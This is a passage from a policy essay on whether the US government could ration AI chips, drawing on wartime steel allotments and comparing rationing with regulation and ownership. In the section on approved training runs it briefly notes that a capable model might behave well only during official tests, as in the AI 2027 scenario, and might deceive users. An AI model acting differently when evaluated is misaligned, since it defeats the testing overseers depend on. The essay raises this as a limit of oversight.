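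China is a better test. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year, yet Schneier and Sanders put Chinese and open-source models only a few months behind the leaders. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips and foreign data centers, so the 4 percent figure understates the computing power available to them. Still, the small gap suggests that computing power affects who reaches a given level first more than it affects who reaches it at all.

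The state would probably find it harder to rank uses of AI chips than uses of steel in wartime. In 1943 everyone on the Requirements Committee wanted to win the war, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could settle disputes between the services, but committee members still argued bitterly over steel. Americans have no such common aim for AI. Some want to beat China, some want to slow its development, and others want better medicine or cheaper software.

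Officials could probably agree to put a few urgent defense projects first. They would find it much harder to decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic should get the next 100 million chip-hours, because that depends on what the country wants from AI. The Korean War plan dealt with a similar problem by setting aside metal for defense and leaving civilians a share based on past use. The same method would be workable for chips, but it would preserve the ranking of companies that the market had already produced.

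**The state can enforce its allotments.** Cloud companies' meters would make enforcement fairly easy for rented chips in the United States, but not for developers' own clusters or data centers abroad. The reports about Amazon and Fable 5 suggest that cloud companies will also tell officials about a customer's problems, though a company that competes with the customer has a motive to exaggerate them.

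Allotting chips would certainly cost the Treasury less than buying AI developers. Buying Anthropic alone, at its June valuation of around $965 billion, would take almost five years of the federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion a year. The senator's tax would avoid the purchase price, though shareholders would surely challenge it in court.

A takeover could also drive away the people who make a developer valuable. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave. According to the Cairo Review, even China avoids seizing its AI companies, partly because a state-run laboratory could lose its best researchers. Allotting chips would not change developers' salaries or management.

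But much of the harm from a ration would not appear in a budget. Businesses would lose access to services, and chips would stand idle while officials reassigned them. If the committee backed the wrong developer, its rivals might not have enough computing to show the mistake. The premise is probably true of a modest ration during a real shortage, but it is doubtful for a permanent one that covered the whole industry.

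### Approved training runs

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Wartime allotments controlled conduct because the government tied them to approved production schedules. The Navy received steel for a certain number of destroyers, and an inspector could visit the shipyard to check whether it was building them.

Officials could try to do the same with training. A developer would describe the planned run's size, purpose, data center and safety tests. If the committee approved, it could release the 347 million chip-hours in four parts of about 87 million each. After each part, officials would test the unfinished model and decide whether the work could continue. This would give them real control over whether a large run began, how big it became and where it took place.

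If 100,000 chips stood idle for a week of testing at each of the three pauses, the developer would lose about 50 million chip-hours, equal to 14.5 percent of the run. It could avoid most of this loss by using the chips for other approved work.

The larger difficulty is that officials could predict much less from a training plan than from a ship's blueprint. They could roughly estimate how capable a model will be from the size of its training run, but not whether it will be good at designing viruses or willing to deceive its users. They would have to find that out by testing, and a capable model might behave well only during the tests, as OpenBrain's model does in the scenario.

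Officials may also have no single training run to approve. *AI 2027* describes a developer, OpenBrain, that by June 2027 trains its model almost continuously instead of starting giant training runs. It uses 6 percent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of the model as programmers and 25 percent for large numbers of small experiments. Officials would face thousands of small jobs that changed every day rather than one large project comparable to a destroyer. A developer could also use computing hours approved for serving customers to produce training data for its next model.

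Once a training run ends, the finished model can be copied and used for years. The dispute over Fable 5 was about a model that Anthropic had already trained and released, so rationing training hours would have been useless by then. Officials could have cut the hours for serving customers, but that would have shut out ordinary users, just as the Commerce Department's letter did.

A state that controls computing can therefore control the scale, place and timing of training, but it has much less control over how a model behaves, who can use it or how well its developer guards it. The committee could attach conditions on behavior, access and security to an allotment, but it would then be running a licensing system with the loss of computing as the penalty. That penalty is far more serious than the act's $10,000 fine, which is a good argument for using allotments to enforce safety rules. But someone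 would still have to write the rules, and Congress could enforce them in other ways.

### Favored firms and political enemies

The companies that most needed computing would try to influence a committee with the power to divide it. The committee would depend on those companies' experts to judge technical claims, and basing shares on past use would protect the largest developers from newcomers. *AI 2027* includes a version of this problem, in which OpenBrain's rivals ask for rules to slow it down, but by then OpenBrain has too much support from the president.

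Politicians could also misuse the power. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party early access to a new model before an election, or approving a model because the president's family has invested in the company that made it. Its examples concern release, but favoritism would be easier to hide in allotments, because an official who cuts a developer's hours by 20 percent can blame the shortage, while one who blocks a release has to explain it to millions of waiting users. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, any cut in that company's share would look like retaliation, even if the committee had good reasons.

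Published formulas and appeals to an independent court would help. But the committee could not publish all its reasons without revealing what each developer planned to train, so outsiders would have to trust some of its decisions without knowing the full reasons. A public owner would have the same temptations and more ways to act on them, since it could also choose the managers.

### Aims and tools

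| Aim | Allocation of computing | Contracts and regulation | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military access | Reserves chip-hours, but not a model or its terms of use | Works well while several developers compete | Settles the terms, at a high price |
| Protection of weights | Can keep work in secure data centers | Provides standards and inspectors | Gives direct control, but needs the same security work |
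| Safety rules | Can cut off a model that fails tests, even before release | Sets the tests and can stop a release quickly | Lets the state order tests, but it then checks itself |
| Slowing or concentrating development | Strong for developers within its reach | Can cap training, but is poor at moving computing to one firm | Strong, and can merge research teams |
| Public control | Limits scale, but leaves managers in charge | Depends on Congress and the courts | Strongest on paper, but gives officials the power |
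| Share of profits | None, unless the state sells allotments | Taxes | Dividends and gains, with the risk of losses |
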